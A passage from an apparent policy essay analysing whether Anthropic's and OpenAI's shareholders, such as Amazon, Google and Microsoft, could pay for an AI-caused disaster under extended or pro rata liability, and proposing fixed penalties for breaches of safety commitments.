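Amazon and Google are the easiest to collect from because they are rich and American, and a receiver would not need thousands of lawsuits to pursue two companies. Amazon had a market value of about $2.5 trillion at the end of 2025, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, about $3.8 trillion. But to raise the money, they would have to sell large parts of their businesses or issue new shares, and buyers would know they were desperate. The other six suppliers are Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC Partners, which is an investment subsidiary of a Taiwanese chipmaker, so a court might have to pursue its parent company abroad.

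Investors who bought in the public offering probably range from index funds to individuals with a few shares. An investor with 1 percent of a portfolio in Anthropic would lose that 1 percent and owe another 11 percent of the portfolio. Most diversified investors could pay this, and brokers could deduct it from their accounts.

The remaining 62 percent would be much harder to collect. Many founders and employees have most of their wealth in the company, so the disaster would ruin them before they were asked to pay. A founder with 1 percent of the shares would owe $143 billion. Venture capital funds pass their gains on to their own investors and hold few other assets. Pursuing those investors, as Hansmann and Kraakman proposed, would multiply the number of claims.

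Foreign governments own some of the shares too. Allocations, which sets up private investment funds, lists GIC, the company that invests Singapore's reserves, among Anthropic's investors. GIC could pay a large bill, but the property of foreign states has special legal protection. Charities also own shares, and Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that two of them have irrevocably given the chief executive, Dario Amodei, the right to vote their shares. Lawmakers might want to exempt charities, but donated shares would then carry no liability even though the chief executive could still vote them.

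### Owners without votes and controllers without shares

Under pro rata liability, the Anthropic investors who would pay the most are ones who normally have no vote. Amazon and Google own Class N stock, which has the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but normally carries no votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two other classes that carry voting power but no claim on profits. A single share, held by a company of the seven founders, has 50.1 percent of the general vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board.

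A pro rata rule would charge the founders only for the ordinary shares they also own, and would charge the trustees nothing. A rule that made controllers liable would cover the founders and perhaps the trustees. But people without a financial interest in the company would have little reason to serve as trustees if they might lose everything they owned.

Amazon and Google have other ways to influence Anthropic. They rent it computing power, and Lichtenberg reports that sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares do not, although there is no sign that they have used these rights to pressure the company. An investor that could owe $2 trillion under extended liability might ask for safety inspections before delivering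 more chips.

The Future of Life Institute's bill could discourage investors from supervising AI companies. An investor that began to direct testing or releases might no longer count as passive, and would then be liable for all the harm.

When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27 percent of the company, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation about 26 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. New investors have since reduced these percentages. If OpenAI caused a disaster that left $10 trillion in damages unpaid, and shareholders were liable in proportion to their 2025 stakes, Microsoft would owe about $2.7 trillion and the foundation about $2.6 trillion.

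Microsoft could pay a good part of its bill. The foundation controls OpenAI but could pay almost nothing, because nearly all its wealth is in OpenAI shares, which the disaster would make worthless. Liability for controllers would therefore raise much less money at OpenAI than pro rata liability would. If it also applied to the foundation's directors personally, however, it would give them a strong reason to be cautious.

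### When the disaster makes the owners poorer

The owners' other property may lose value in the same disaster, as happened to many bankers who faced assessments in the Depression. American share prices fell by about a third between February 19 and March 23, 2020, as the coronavirus spread. If Amazon lost a third of its end-of-2025 value, the entire company would be worth less than $1.7 trillion, which would not cover its $2.1 trillion bill. Share prices recovered within months in 2020, so a court that allowed payment over several years might collect more.

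A disaster caused by AI would especially hurt Anthropic's largest shareholders, Google and Amazon. Governments might restrict the use of powerful models, which would reduce demand for their chips and data centers. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least about $121 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. Both companies would lose most of this income if Anthropic failed. Google's parent, Alphabet, has also reported an unrealized gain of $117 billion on its stake, which it would then have to write off.

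If Amazon and Google paid half of their bills and all the other shareholders together paid a tenth of theirs, the total would be about $3 trillion. Counting their investment as well, the owners would bear 30 percent of the harm, which is nearly twice as much as under double liability but far below the 100 percent that "unlimited" suggests. These payment rates are guesses. The historical rate of 52 percent is a poor guide to a bill of eleven times the market price.

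Friedman's rule would draw on some of the same wealth. Google and Amazon develop their own AI models, so they might have to pay for a disaster caused by Anthropic as fellow developers, even if they owned none of its shares. If lawmakers adopted both rules, they would have to decide whether a payment under one reduced what a company owed under the other.

### Paying for a breach instead of a disaster

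Liability payments could not compensate anyone for human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect them. The owners would be dead too, so they would have no use for the money that limited liability protects. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance of an extinction-level event caused by AI at 5 percent.

Lawmakers could instead require a payment when a company breaks a safety commitment, whether or not anyone is hurt. For instance, a company might promise to test whether each new model can help design a virus, and to keep the model from customers until it passes. If the company skipped the test, it would owe a fixed sum, due while markets and courts were still working normally.

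The sum could be much smaller because breaches are more common than disasters and easier to prove. Suppose skipping the test saves $500 million and raises the chance of the $16 trillion pandemic by 1 in 10,000. The expected harm is $1.6 billion, so the company should run the test. Under single liability, skipping it costs the owners an average of only $175 million. Double liability on market value raises this to $266 million, which is still less than the $500 million saved.

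Under single liability, a penalty of $650 million would remove the owners' gain from skipping the test if the company had a 50 percent chance of being caught. That is 0.04 percent of Anthropic's market value, and the company could easily pay it in cash. Its shareholders would bear the loss in proportion to their shares, without anyone having to sue them. Extended liability for a breach would be useful mainly at developers with little money, or where the chance of detection was tiny. If the authorities discovered only one breach in 1,000, the penalty would have to be $325 billion, more than Anthropic's cash.

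Actual penalties are far lower. California's law on advanced AI models caps them at $1 million per violation. The Future of Life Institute's bill would generally let a state attorney general seek up to $5 million, and only after a catastrophe. With a 50% chance of detection, a $5 million penalty would reduce the $500 million saved by an average of $2.5 million.

A company's own board could not credibly decide whether its shareholders must pay. A regulator could decide quickly but might give way to political pressure, either to make shareholders pay or to spare them. A court would be more independent but could take years. In one compromise, an outside auditor would make the first finding and a court would hear appeals, with the money held in a separate account in the meantime.

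Victims of a disaster have to prove that a particular model caused their injuries. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank password was stolen with the help of AI might never learn that AI was involved. A breach rule avoids this problem because it requires proof only that the company failed to do what it had promised. Proving a breach still requires access to the company's records. Evaluators who work inside the company could supply this evidence, and Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as accepting such evaluators. Employees who reported breaches could receive part of the penalty.

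A breach would be harder to prove if the commitment were vague. It is easy to show that a company did not run a named test, but harder to show that its safeguards were less than "appropriate". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that US state laws increasingly focus on requiring developers to publish and implement safety frameworks. When companies write these frameworks themselves, a large penalty for breaking a promise gives them a reason to promise less. Legislators would therefore have to specify some of the content, such as which tests to run and which results must stop a release.

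With a fixed penalty, investors would know in advance what they might owe, which they cannot know under unlimited liability. But the same penalty would not suit every breach. A penalty of $650 million for filing a report a day late would make companies spend too much on paperwork, and might lead them to hide mistakes they would otherwise correct. The penalty should depend on how much the breach saved the company, how much danger it created and how likely the authorities were to discover it. A discount for companies that reported their own breaches would make concealment less attractive.

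Shareholders could accept extended liability voluntarily. A new AI company could include the rule in its founding certificate. Anthropic's founders have a majority of the general vote, but investors who bought shares on the understanding that they would owe nothing more would probably sue if the founders tried to add the rule.

More simply, large shareholders could place some of their shares with an independent trustee and forfeit them after a breach. One percent of Anthropic's existing shares was worth about $13 billion at the first day's close. The trustee would already have the shares, so nobody would need to collect from the shareholders. The penalty would also fall on people who had agreed to it, instead of being spread over everyone with a retirement account.

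Founders might agree to extended liability to persuade governments and business customers that their promises were serious. Investors who own shares in every large company have reason to agree because a shortcut that saved Anthropic $500 million would bring them very little, while a pandemic would reduce the value of almost everything else they owned. Venture capital funds whose success depends on a few AI companies have less to gain from agreeing. Potential victims also would not reward the promise, as bank depositors could. Without a law, companies would therefore probably offer too little.

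### Would the owners become more careful?

The evidence from banks gives some reason to expect that AI companies' owners would take more care if they had more to lose. Aldunate and colleagues found 23 percent less distress among banks whose owners had a quarter to a half more to lose. Double liability on Anthropic's market value would increase what its owners could lose by about half, after allowing for uncollected assessments. Anthropic's founders run the company and own some of its shares, like the bank directors whose own property was at risk.

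AI companies differ from banks in two important ways. Banks failed often enough that their owners had to take the possibility seriously, whereas an AI company may never cause a disaster whose damages exceed the company's value. Bank directors could also pay at least part of an assessment from their other property. An assessment equal to the market value of a founder's Anthropic shares might be many times everything else the founder owned, so only the part the founder could pay would add to the threat.

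Managers who ignored their personal liability might still respond to the share price. With a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of the $16 trillion disaster and an interest rate of 5 percent, double liability on market value would lower the company's value by about $18 billion, or 1 percent. Unlimited liability would lower it by about $60 billion if shareholders paid $3 trillion, and by $285 billion, or 16 percent, if they paid in full. The shares fell by 8 percent on their second day of trading, so managers could easily overlook a 1 percent effect, but not a 16 percent one. For liability to affect the price this way, investors would also have to estimate the chance of a kind of disaster that has never happened.

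### Would ownership or investment move elsewhere?

Amazon could avoid much of its liability while staying invested in Anthropic. According to Lichtenberg, converting all the notes it still holds would raise its stake from 14.6 to 23.6 percent. Under a pro rata rule that covered only shareholders, this would increase its bill for the $16 trillion disaster by almost $1.3 trillion. Amazon would have good reason to keep the notes unconverted, since they rise in value with the shares but would carry no liability. A statute for AI companies would probably need to define such notes explicitly as shares.

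Amazon and Google might also sell their existing shares to people from whom courts could not collect. Such sales would change who votes at Anthropic, because Class N shares generally become ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. A law meant to give rich shareholders more reason to supervise the company could therefore replace them with voters who had nothing to lose beyond their shares. The founders would keep their majority of the general vote, which would limit the new voters' influence.

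Higher liability would also make it harder to pay for new data centers. Anthropic raised $117 billion in November from investors who expected to lose no more than they put in. The same investors would pay less for shares that might cost them another $1,070 each, and some would not buy at all. Developers could respond by borrowing more, raising money from foreign governments, or training their models in countries with no such rule. In the last case, the danger would remain, but American victims might lose their best chance of collecting anything.

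Whether slower investment is a loss depends on how dangerous the models are. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11 percent in the third quarter, according to Bloomberg figures that Mowshowitz cites, which put its operating profit at an annual rate of about $7.4 billion. If the chance of the $16 trillion disaster is 1 in 1,000 a year, fully liable owners would face an expected loss of $16 billion a year, more than twice that profit. They would continue only if they expected the business to become far more profitable or could make it safer. Closing it might still be a mistake if customers and patients gained a great deal from AI in ways that the company's accounts didn't reflect. At a chance of 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would be $1.6 billion a year, which the owners could pay out of current profits.
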